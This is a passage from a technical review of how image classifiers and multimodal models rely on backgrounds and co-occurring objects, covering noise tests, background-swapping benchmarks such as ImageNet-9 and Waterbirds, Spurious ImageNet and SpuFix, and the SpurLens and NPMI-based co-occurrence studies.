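| ViT-T/16 | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 25.1 | 0.52 |

The DeiT has a much smaller gap than the CLIP model but a higher RCS, because it makes so few errors. The comparison between the CLIP model and ViT-T/16, a very small transformer, is more troubling. Noise on the core region reduced the CLIP model's accuracy 2.2 times as much as noise elsewhere did, and the small transformer's 2.0 times as much, yet the small transformer's RCS is more than four times as high. The small transformer's average accuracy under noise is below 0.5, so the formula compares its correct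 answers, while the CLIP model's score includes the 27% of images that it mislabels without noise. RFS and RCS are safest for comparing networks with similar accuracy both with and without noise.

### Does sensitivity show reliance?

Singla and colleagues state the assumption behind these tests, which is that noise in a region should have no effect if the network doesn't use the region's content. Under this assumption, a loss of accuracy shows that the network does use it. But noise also adds a texture that may not have been in the training data, and that texture can disturb the output even if the network never used the original content.

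An invented example shows how this could happen in a ResNet, which averages its final filter responses over the whole picture. Suppose the final grid has 49 positions, and a truck covers 12 of them. A truck detector responds with 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 12/49, or 0.24. A frog detector responds with 0 everywhere. Now suppose noise is added to the other 37 positions, and it resembles frog skin enough that the frog detector responds with 0.4 at each of them. The frog detector's average rises to 0.30, so the network classifies the picture as a frog. The network then appears highly sensitive to the background, even though it used no background cue and replacing the road behind the truck with a field would have changed nothing.

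Noise in the background could also degrade the features that a network computes at the object's positions, even when the object itself is unaltered, because later filters and attention both draw on other parts of the image.

There is good evidence that editing part of an image can itself affect a classifier's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet pictures and tested a ResNet-50 on them. When they removed a random half of each picture, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that resemble the pattern of black squares. The network often changed its answer even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of its new answers had little to do with the original one.

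When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on pictures with half of the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable. The retrained network saw no more of each picture than the original had, so a large part of the original instability must have come from the unfamiliar black squares. This result doesn't show how large the effect of unfamiliarity is in RIVAL10, where the noise follows the outline of the object instead of forming a grid of squares.

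Moayeri and colleagues also painted the backgrounds grey, and the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. They then fitted new linear heads on grey-background images. If the old heads had only given too much weight to background features, new heads could have shifted that weight to the object. But only the transformers recovered high accuracy, which is hard to explain by background reliance alone. Either the other networks had extracted too little information about the object in the first place, or the grey background had degraded that information before it reached the head. Moayeri and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and suggest that changing one region affects how ResNets process the unchanged regions.

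The noise test can also miss reliance, because random noise averages out over an area and barely changes a region's overall colour. At the lowest noise level, the average colour of a 16-by-16 patch typically shifts by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a network that recognizes ships by a broad area of blue could lose little accuracy. Even at the highest level, some colour difference remains after noise and clipping, with a value of 0.2 averaging about 0.37 and a value of 0.8 about 0.63.

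Adding noise to the object has a similar weakness, because the border between the noisy and clean regions traces the object's outline. A network that recognizes objects by shape, a core feature, might still classify a noisy horse correctly from its silhouette. Its accuracy under foreground noise would stay high and its RFS would be low, so the test would understate its reliance on the object.

Accuracy can also stay the same when a network relies on the background in many images, because noise there may fix as many errors as it causes. Noise outside the core region raised accuracy for four of the 42 networks that Singla and colleagues tested, including a 4-point gain for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network. The background had plausibly misled these networks in some images, so the noise fixed more errors than it caused.

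### Tests that could separate the two

The simplest check would use the same masks and the same noise. Some RIVAL10 pictures presumably have plain backgrounds, such as a blank wall, that are unrelated to the class. If noise on a blank wall lowers accuracy as much as noise on water or twigs, the noise itself causes the drop. If it lowers accuracy much less, the network was probably using the water and the twigs. For a fair comparison, the objects in both sets of pictures would have to be similar in size and in how hard they are to recognize.

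Training a network on noise can make the noise familiar, but it also changes the network. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with noise added outside the core region in randomly chosen batches. Accuracy under such noise rose from 52.0% to 59.2%, and RCS from 0.62 to 0.69, though the results varied considerably over four training runs. Adding a penalty on the network's sensitivity to non-core pixels raised these figures to 63.9% and 0.76. The networks may have learned to use the background less, or to tolerate noise in it. Testing them on natural pictures with changed backgrounds would help distinguish these explanations.

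With transformers, researchers can remove a region without painting over it by dropping the tokens for its patches, so that the network processes only the remaining ones. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, its prediction usually stayed the same, and when it changed, the new prediction was still related to the picture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the same technique for this reason. The technique doesn't work for ResNets, which need a complete grid of pixels. It also leaves a rough silhouette of the object, because each remaining token carries a code for its position, which reveals where the gaps are.

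*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) tests networks that identify individual jaguars from photographs. Blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that can reveal its pose and the framing of the shot, so the study uses an image generator to fill the hole with scenery. It then divides the network's score on these empty scenes by its score on the animal alone, and a lower ratio indicates less reliance on the background. The study also reports the ratio with the hole left unfilled, and comparing the two ratios shows how much the silhouette contributes.

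Photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object can test reliance on that feature without any image editing. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes Spurious ImageNet, a collection of such photographs for ImageNet classes. The test measures how reliably a network gives a higher class score to real examples of the class than to these photographs. A perfect result is 1, and a result well below 1 means that the spurious feature alone often produces a high score for the class. Spurious features strongly influenced every tested network that was trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. This is direct evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show how much the feature matters when the object is also present.

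Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones on RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, and on three benchmarks that add no noise: ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and ObjectNet. They concluded that the adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds. Unfamiliar noise can't explain the results on the last three benchmarks, so the low RFS of these networks probably reflects some real reliance on backgrounds. The same may not be true of other kinds of network with low RFS.

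Some newer work on backgrounds does not use noise. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP on controlled variations of the same image. *ForAug* uses a measure called foreground focus, based on saliency maps. It divides the share of a map's total importance that falls on the object by the share of the picture that the object covers. If an object fills 25% of the picture and receives 60% of the importance, the foreground focus is 2.4. A map with equal importance at every pixel scores 1. This measure corrects for object size and requires no unnatural pixels, but it is only as reliable as the saliency maps. In the RIVAL10 study, networks with very different RFS had maps that overlapped the object to a similar degree.

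The RFS and RCS values above are all for networks from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. Moayeri and colleagues have published their noise-test scripts and fitted linear heads, so testing a newer network would mainly require fitting one more head.

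## Changing the background behind an object

Noise can lower a network's accuracy even if the network never used what the noise covered. Cutting an object out of its photograph and pasting it onto another background avoids much of this problem. Every pixel still comes from a real photograph, but the new background can suggest a different class.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

To build ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. ImageNet has no object masks, so they started from its bounding boxes and separated the objects from their surroundings with GrabCut, an older algorithm that needs no training. They then went through the test images by hand and removed the bad cut-outs. Each image comes in eight versions:

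| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with repeated background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

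They did not use neural networks to fill the holes, because a network might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect.

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. It was 6 to 14 percentage points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures of the nine classes. Two copies of ResNet-50 show how the parts of the measure behave:

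| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same isolates the effect of a mismatched background better than comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs. Both mixed versions contain rough edges and traces of the old background left by pasting, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of the effect of these flaws. The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, but 13.9 of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the object.

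The control is imperfect because any trace of the old background is a clue to the correct class, which could help the network on Mixed-Rand and make the gap too small. A ragged edge may also stand out more when the old and new scenes have different colours, which would make the gap too large.

The table also shows that a small gap doesn't mean high accuracy on misleading backgrounds. The two networks did almost equally well on Mixed-Rand, and the ImageNet-trained one had a smaller gap because it did worse on Mixed-Same. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why ImageNet training goes with smaller gaps. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes hardly changed it, so they left the question open.

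They also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a ResNet-50 predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since an object counts if just one of the many backgrounds tried has this effect. Any single background worked on fewer objects, although the most effective insect background still made the model label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

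The estimate that about 35% of pictures need their original background may be too high. It comes from a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 images. That network lost 12 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still suggested the right class, so perhaps a third of the 35% reflects the cutting and pasting. In about 3% of the network's predictions, the original background instead caused the error.

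### Training on random backgrounds

If pictures with random backgrounds expose the problem, training on them might fix it. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on all the others:

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
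| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |

Training on Mixed-Rand eliminated the 20-point background gap. The network also did little better than chance (11%) when given only a background. However, its accuracy on the original photographs fell by about 13 points.

Most of this loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures, not from giving up useful context. The network trained on Mixed-Same (middle row) could still use backgrounds, yet it lost 11 points on the originals. Better cut-outs might reduce the loss.

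### More accurate networks use backgrounds more and withstand changes better

Xiao and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally also more accurate on every version of ImageNet-9, including those that show only backgrounds. But accuracy rose faster on the mixed versions, and the background gap tended to shrink. MobileNetV3, a small network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate network in their main comparison, at 80.0%, scored 20.6% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 7.8 points. The trend was loose, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap but ranked third of the five networks in accuracy.

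These results are compatible. A better network can extract more information from the background and still follow the object when the two disagree.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026), a much newer test, supports the second half of the finding. Li pasted eight kinds of animals and vehicles onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. A pairing assigns each kind of object a different background, such as the sea for trucks. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested the other half on new photographs. To limit the influence of pasting, Li counted only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when objects were pasted back into their original photographs. Their average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet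 accuracy generally lost the most.

Most of the drop came from a few combinations, especially airplanes in front of buildings and trucks in front of the sea. Compared with a plain grey background, a building behind an airplane lowered accuracy by 51 points, while sky lowered it by 6 and clouds by 4. This looks like reliance on the sky. Buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in Li's source collection, so rarity alone can't explain why they were the worst background. The sea, by contrast, appears in only 2% of the truck photographs.

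### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

ImageNet-9 mostly tests networks that learned from ordinary photographs. In Waterbirds, researchers also control how strongly the background predicts the label during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs using its masks. They pasted them onto water scenes (oceans and natural lakes) or land scenes (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The label and the scene together define four groups:

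| Training images | Land scene | Water scene |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, is needed because an average can hide errors on a small group. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy, so a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points. Their ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

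The same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the images, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends as much on the training procedure as on the architecture. A difference in training probably explains why the standard ResNet-50 in Roder and Schweighofer's study scored 74.9% rather than 60.0%.

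Sagawa and colleagues proposed a remedy called group DRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. It raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% when the network trained until it fitted every training image, and to 86.0% when training stopped after one pass. Early stopping helped because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so reweighting the groups has little effect.

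Waterbirds has some wrong labels and ambiguous backgrounds. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script matches parts of species names and wrongly labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. A network can therefore be marked wrong for correctly classifying a meadowlark as a landbird. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) notes that many scenes are hard to tell apart, since some "water" pictures show a tiny pond that mostly reflects the trees around it. Some birds in the "water" groups are therefore effectively on land.

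### Training without any exceptions

Group DRO needs training images that break the link between bird and scene, but a real dataset may have none. Roder and Schweighofer tested existing methods on Waterbirds with and without its 240 such images, and compared them with their own method, AutoBackSwap, which creates the missing combinations of bird and scene.

AutoBackSwap starts with a small set of images in which a person has marked the squares of a 16-by-16 grid that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 images in a little over four hours. A detector trained on these marks then separates object from background in the whole training set. A second network fills the holes left in the backgrounds. The classifier trains on objects that have been rotated, resized, moved and pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

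| Worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 | With the exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Older image-editing method with exact masks | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

DFR retrains only the last layer of a network, using equal numbers of images from each group. When the exceptions were available, this worked almost as well as AutoBackSwap. Without them, balancing the two remaining groups left every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, so the background still predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was then 15.1%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the network usually classified birds by the background when the two didn't match.

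The comparison somewhat favours AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer chose every method's settings with the exceptions present and reused them without the exceptions, though no settings could have supplied the missing images. A larger concern is that the Waterbirds test images are also pasted, so AutoBackSwap trains on the same kind of picture that the test uses. Spawrious avoids this problem because its dog pictures come from an image generator and contain no cut-outs. In Roder and Schweighofer's results on Spawrious, AutoBackSwap had a worst-group accuracy 10 to 38 points higher than standard training in five of the six versions and was level with it in the sixth, so the gain can't come only from practice with pasted edges.

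Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. They gave SAM 3 the two class names and counted the one with the larger mask as its answer. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.0%, and CLIP's was 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a chat model that accepts images, scored 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction.

Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove the problem by itself. But the class names may explain part of the low scores, because "landbird" is a rare word and "waterbird" naturally describes any bird on a lake. On Spawrious, where the classes are familiar dog breeds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the models had seen many dogs during pretraining, and that dog breeds are not strongly associated with particular scenes.

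### Small and off-centre objects

Most objects in ImageNet are near the centre of the picture, and their bounding boxes cover about half of it. *Corner Cases* describes a test in which researchers erased the objects, filled the holes with plausible scenery and counted how often a network still predicted the class. The paper reports stronger background cues for small or off-centre objects, but the correlation across classes was weak.

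The study's dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, varies size and position directly. It takes the rectangular box around each object, shrinks it to one of three sizes and pastes it in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel image. The background is either the object's own, with the original object painted out, or one from a random image. A ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on the ordinary photographs scored as follows:

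| Box width (share of image) | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels (25%) | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 pixels (14%) | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 pixels (6%) | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

When the background changed, the network kept 71% of its accuracy with the largest box in the centre and 23% with the smallest. Position mattered much less for this network, although another network lost 15 points of accuracy when the smallest box was moved to the corner of its own background.

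Small objects are harder to recognize on any background, so the left-hand columns are needed as a baseline. The random backgrounds also make the effect look somewhat larger than it is, because they often still contain cues to their own class after the original object is removed, and sometimes contain a second object. When the pasted box covers only 6% of a picture, a network that predicts something in the rest of the picture is making an understandable mistake.

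Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found a similar effect of object size without shrinking the objects. They studied retrieval, in which a network finds other pictures of the same kind of object, and painted everything outside the object grey. Averaged over ten networks, retrieval kept 20% of its accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. They point out that some of the lost context was useful evidence, so the result measures dependence on the surroundings in general, not spurious dependence alone.

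Fine-tuning can reduce the effect. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background scored 54.5% on the smallest boxes in the corner of a random background, compared with 60.8% on their own background. Methods designed to protect the worst-performing groups added little to ordinary fine-tuning on these images, and one of them lowered accuracy.

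### Problems caused by pasting

Besides its background, a pasted picture differs from a photograph most obviously in the edge of the cut-out. Pasting an object back where it came from tests the effect of that edge. When Li did this with 800 objects, the number of correct answers changed by more than eight for two of the 20 classifiers, and for six of the 20 on a second set of photographs, so pasting alone affects some classifiers. But it had little influence on the comparison between backgrounds. Blurring the edges of the masks changed the accuracy drop from 6.5 to 6.2 points, and trimming one pixel from the edges had a similarly small effect.

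People drew those masks. Automatic masks can leave a rim of the old background around the object, which can reveal the correct class. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) therefore describes making half-transparent mask pixels fully opaque, then slightly smoothing the edge. In training, a small rim seems to do less harm than a missing part of the object. When Roder and Schweighofer deliberately marked too much of each picture as bird, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, but it fell sharply when they marked too little.

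The boxes in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet include some of the original background around each object. *Corner Cases* also reports results with automatic outlines instead of boxes. For the largest objects in the centre of a random background, the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, fell from 67.4% with boxes to 42.9% with outlines. *Corner Cases* attributes the drop to poor outlines of small and thin objects such as insects. Losing the original background could be another reason, in which case the results with boxes understate how much networks depend on the background.

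Removing an object can also leave traces of it in the background. Even a clean rectangle in its place reveals the object's size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it had never seen a background, yet it scored about 23%, twice the chance level, on pictures with the objects covered up. Accuracy on such pictures therefore partly reflects the shape of the covered area.

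Scale is easier to control. Li resized every object so that its longer side was 134 pixels, which makes a cat as big as a train. This removes a legitimate cue and probably lowers accuracy overall, but it can't explain a difference in accuracy between two backgrounds, because each object is the same size on both.

Implausible scenes are the hardest problem to remove. A truck pasted onto the sea has no waterline, no shadow and the wrong light. A network may misclassify it because it associates the sea with ships, or because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. Mixed-Same doesn't separate these explanations, since a background from the object's own class usually makes the picture more plausible as well as being associated with the right label. Unedited photographs of animals in unusual places, like those in the benchmark CounterAnimal, avoid the problem, but the animals can also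 differ in pose, distance and lighting from those photographed in usual places.

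## Testing single attributes and co-occurring objects

Replacing a background changes everything in it at once. If a network then stops recognizing a ship, it may have depended on the water, the horizon or a dock. To find out which cue matters, researchers change one part of the object or one thing near it at a time.

### Greying out one attribute

Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10's attribute masks to paint a single attribute, such as a truck's wheels, grey and measured how much accuracy fell. For most combinations of attribute and model, the loss was under 1 percentage point. The CLIP ResNets had the largest loss, about 3.5 points on average.

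The test leaves out the seven attributes that describe the whole object, such as "hairy" and "metallic", because greying out the "hairy" part of a dog would remove the dog. This exclusion was unavoidable, but these attributes may be especially useful for classification. A metallic surface, for example, largely separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes.

Moayeri and colleagues take the small losses to suggest that attributes people find informative are not very important to the networks. Yet their linear classifier reached 93.3% accuracy from the attribute labels alone. If the networks don't use these attributes, they must get the same information elsewhere, such as from the object's overall shape or the background. Or the networks may use the attributes, but losing one has little effect because the rest are still visible.

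### Ignored or redundant?

A made-up example shows why removing attributes one at a time can't settle this. Two networks predict "plane" whenever their score is above 2. Let $w$, $t$ and $s$ equal 1 if the wings, the tail and the sky are visible, and 0 otherwise. Network A computes $6\max(w,t)$, so either the wings or the tail is enough. Network B computes $6s$, so its prediction depends only on the sky.

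| Picture | Score of network A | Score of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| Wings removed | 6 | 6 |
| Tail removed | 6 | 6 |
| Wings and tail removed | 0 | 6 |

Removing one part at a time doesn't change either network's accuracy. Network A's dependence on the wings and tail shows up only when both are removed together. Recording scores instead of accuracy would reveal the dependence in some cases. For example, if network A computed $3w+3t$, each single removal would halve its score without changing the prediction. With the maximum instead of this sum, a single removal doesn't change the score either.

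A joint test on RIVAL10 would compare the drop in accuracy from removing two attributes together with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. A much larger joint drop would suggest that the attributes are redundant. If accuracy stayed high even with every masked part removed, the networks would probably not be using those parts. Because removing more attributes also removes more of the object, the test would need a control, such as greying out equally large areas elsewhere on the same objects. It would also need pictures with plain backgrounds, since a network that normally uses wings might use the sky when the wings are removed.

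Redundancy probably explains at least some of the result, because many of the attributes occur together, as a horse's mane, ears and tail do. Some single neurons respond where a dog has floppy ears, so at least one network detects that attribute. Neither fact shows how much the final prediction depends on any one attribute. Dropping one attribute at a time from the linear classifier trained on labels would be an easy way to test for redundancy. If that classifier also lost less than a point, similar losses in the image networks would be weak evidence about whether they use the attribute.

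Greying out shares two weaknesses with the noise test. A grey wing keeps its outline, so the measured losses may be too small. The unfamiliar patch can also disturb a network by itself, which could explain part of the CLIP ResNets' larger loss.

### Noise on a spurious cue

Researchers can test spurious features in a similar way, by adding noise to the regions that Salient ImageNet's masks mark as spurious. The drop in accuracy varies greatly by class, which an average over classes would hide. In Singla and Feizi's original study, the noise lowered accuracy far more for ostriches than for triumphal arches.

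These losses are hard to interpret, however, because spurious masks can spill onto the object. Some of the drop in accuracy on ostrich images could therefore come from noise on the ostrich itself. Accuracy under noise on spurious masks is also hard to compare with accuracy under noise on core masks, because only 357 classes have a spurious feature and 985 have a core one, so the two were measured on different sets of images.

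For these reasons, Singla and colleagues switched to adding noise everywhere outside the core region. This made the comparison fairer, but it no longer isolates a particular cue. A drop in accuracy could come from noise in the water, the sky or anything else outside that region.

They also found that a feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. One neuron appears to respond to mountains. Workers judged it core for classes such as valley and volcano, but spurious for alpine ibex, marmot and ski. The problem is how much particular classes depend on the neuron, so deleting it would harm some classes while helping others.

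### Photographs of the cue without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* argues that noise tests don't show whether a cue can trigger a label by itself. The paper calls a spurious feature harmful if it can do this, as when a network labels a bird feeder with no birds "hummingbird". Ordinary test accuracy won't reveal this fault, because every test image labelled "hummingbird" should contain a hummingbird. Harm can also arise when two classes share a cue. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but are more common with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

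The researchers looked for such cues in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they multiplied the network's 2,048 final features by their weights in the class score. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the class's training images differ most. The class score of an image $x$ is the sum of the contributions $\alpha_l(x)$ from each component $l$, plus a constant. A component can correspond to a subgroup of the training images, such as the roughly 15% of hummingbird images in which a feeder is visible. One person inspected ten components per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

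The Spurious ImageNet test set covers 100 of these features, with 75 photographs for each. The researchers used $\alpha_l$ to search nine million photographs. They kept a photograph if two people agreed that it showed the feature without the object and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the object.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one real test image of hummingbirds and one photograph of a feeder without a hummingbird. The AUC is the probability that the network assigns "hummingbird" a higher probability on the real one. With 50 test images and 75 cue photographs there are 3,750 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.63 means that the network gets the order wrong in about 1,390 of them. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers average the AUC over the 100 classes:

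| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 |

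The larger version of ImageNet probably helps because it has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it therefore rewards a network for distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird. The classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" still remained strongly affected.

The test includes only photographs that fooled at least half of the four classifiers, so it can't measure how often an ordinary bird feeder leads to the label "hummingbird". It could also be unusually hard for networks that resemble those four. The adversarially trained network in the table was one of them, but another adversarially trained ResNet-50 that wasn't used in the selection scored almost as low, at 0.651.

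A high AUC doesn't guarantee correct labels either. If a network gives the class "hummingbird" a probability of 0.99 on images of hummingbirds and 0.90 on images of empty feeders, it has a perfect AUC but labels every empty feeder "hummingbird".

The same decomposition allows a direct intervention, which the researchers call SpuFix. It subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components $S_k$ from the score $f_k$ of class $k$:

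$$f_k^{\mathrm{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

SpuFix changes only that class's score, so a feature such as mountains can stop counting towards "marmot" and still count towards "volcano". It doesn't change any pixels, so it adds no unfamiliar noise or grey patch that could disrupt the prediction. SpuFix raised the mean AUC of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. Transferring the correction to stronger networks raised the AUC by at most 0.025. The components may not match those networks' features well, or the networks may encode the same cue in several directions, so removing one leaves the others in place.

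### Testing cues in multimodal language models

Inspecting neurons or components takes human effort and covers only the cues that one network has learned. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such cues in multimodal language models, which are chat models that accept images. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear near it, and further questions remove unsuitable suggestions, such as parts of the object itself. A detector then scores every image for each remaining cue. The tested model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present in each of the 50 or 100 images that score highest for a cue and the same number that score lowest.

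The first measure uses images that contain the object. The perception accuracy gap (PA gap) shows how much more often the model recognizes the object when the cue is there too:

$$\text{PA gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

The hallucination rate gap (HR gap) uses images without the object, where every "yes" is an error:

$$\text{HR gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, no cue})$$

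For Llama-3.2 and fire hydrants, for example, street scenes are the cue. The model recognized 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. It also reported a nonexistent hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest gap for each class and averaged the results. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, they found:

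| Model | Recognized, with cue | Recognized, without cue | Hallucinated, with cue | Hallucinated, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These gaps probably overstate a typical cue's effect, because picking the largest of many differences favors those that chance has enlarged. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of objects whatever else is in the picture, and 20 unrelated cues each divide the images at random into groups of 100. The largest of the 20 gaps would average about 8 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that the signals were statistically significant, so luck alone doesn't explain them, but their exact sizes are less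 certain.

A cue can also correlate with other properties of the object. Hydrants away from roads may be smaller, partly hidden or unusual in design, and the test doesn't hold these properties constant. The HR gap avoids this problem because it uses images with no hydrant.

Changing the prompt did not remove the models' dependence on spurious cues. Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its recognition rates on Hard ImageNet, but it also raised the hallucination rate on images with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. PA gaps of about 7 to 10 points remained in the three models tested even when the prompt named the strongest cue. Part of the dependence seems to arise before the language model is involved. When Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of an image encoder, they found an average gap of about 6 points, similar to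 the gap for the whole Qwen2-VL model.

The results don't show how much the strongest current models depend on such cues, because all five models in the table are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, Qwen3.5, is a nine-billion-parameter model from February 2026.

### Objects in unusual company

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured whether models recognize an object less well when it appears beside things that rarely accompany it. They define typical company using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two kinds of object share an image with how often they would do so by chance:

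$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of images that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both. Suppose that out of 100,000 images, 1,000 show a toaster, 2,000 show a microwave and 200 show both. We would expect 20 images with both by chance, so the ratio is 10 and the NPMI is $\log 10/\log 500$, or 0.37. A value of 0 means the objects appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 means they always appear together, and −1 means they never do. Dividing by $-\log p(a,b)$ makes the scores of common and rare objects comparable.

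For each kind of object in COCO, the researchers compared photographs containing its most typical companions (roughly the top fifth by NPMI) with photographs containing its least typical ones, excluding images with both. Across five model families, the accuracy gap between the two groups ranged from 5.4 points for a large object detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. These gaps are not directly comparable because the families use different accuracy measures. The two groups of photographs may also differ in clutter or object size. Some pairs, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never occur together in COCO's training images.

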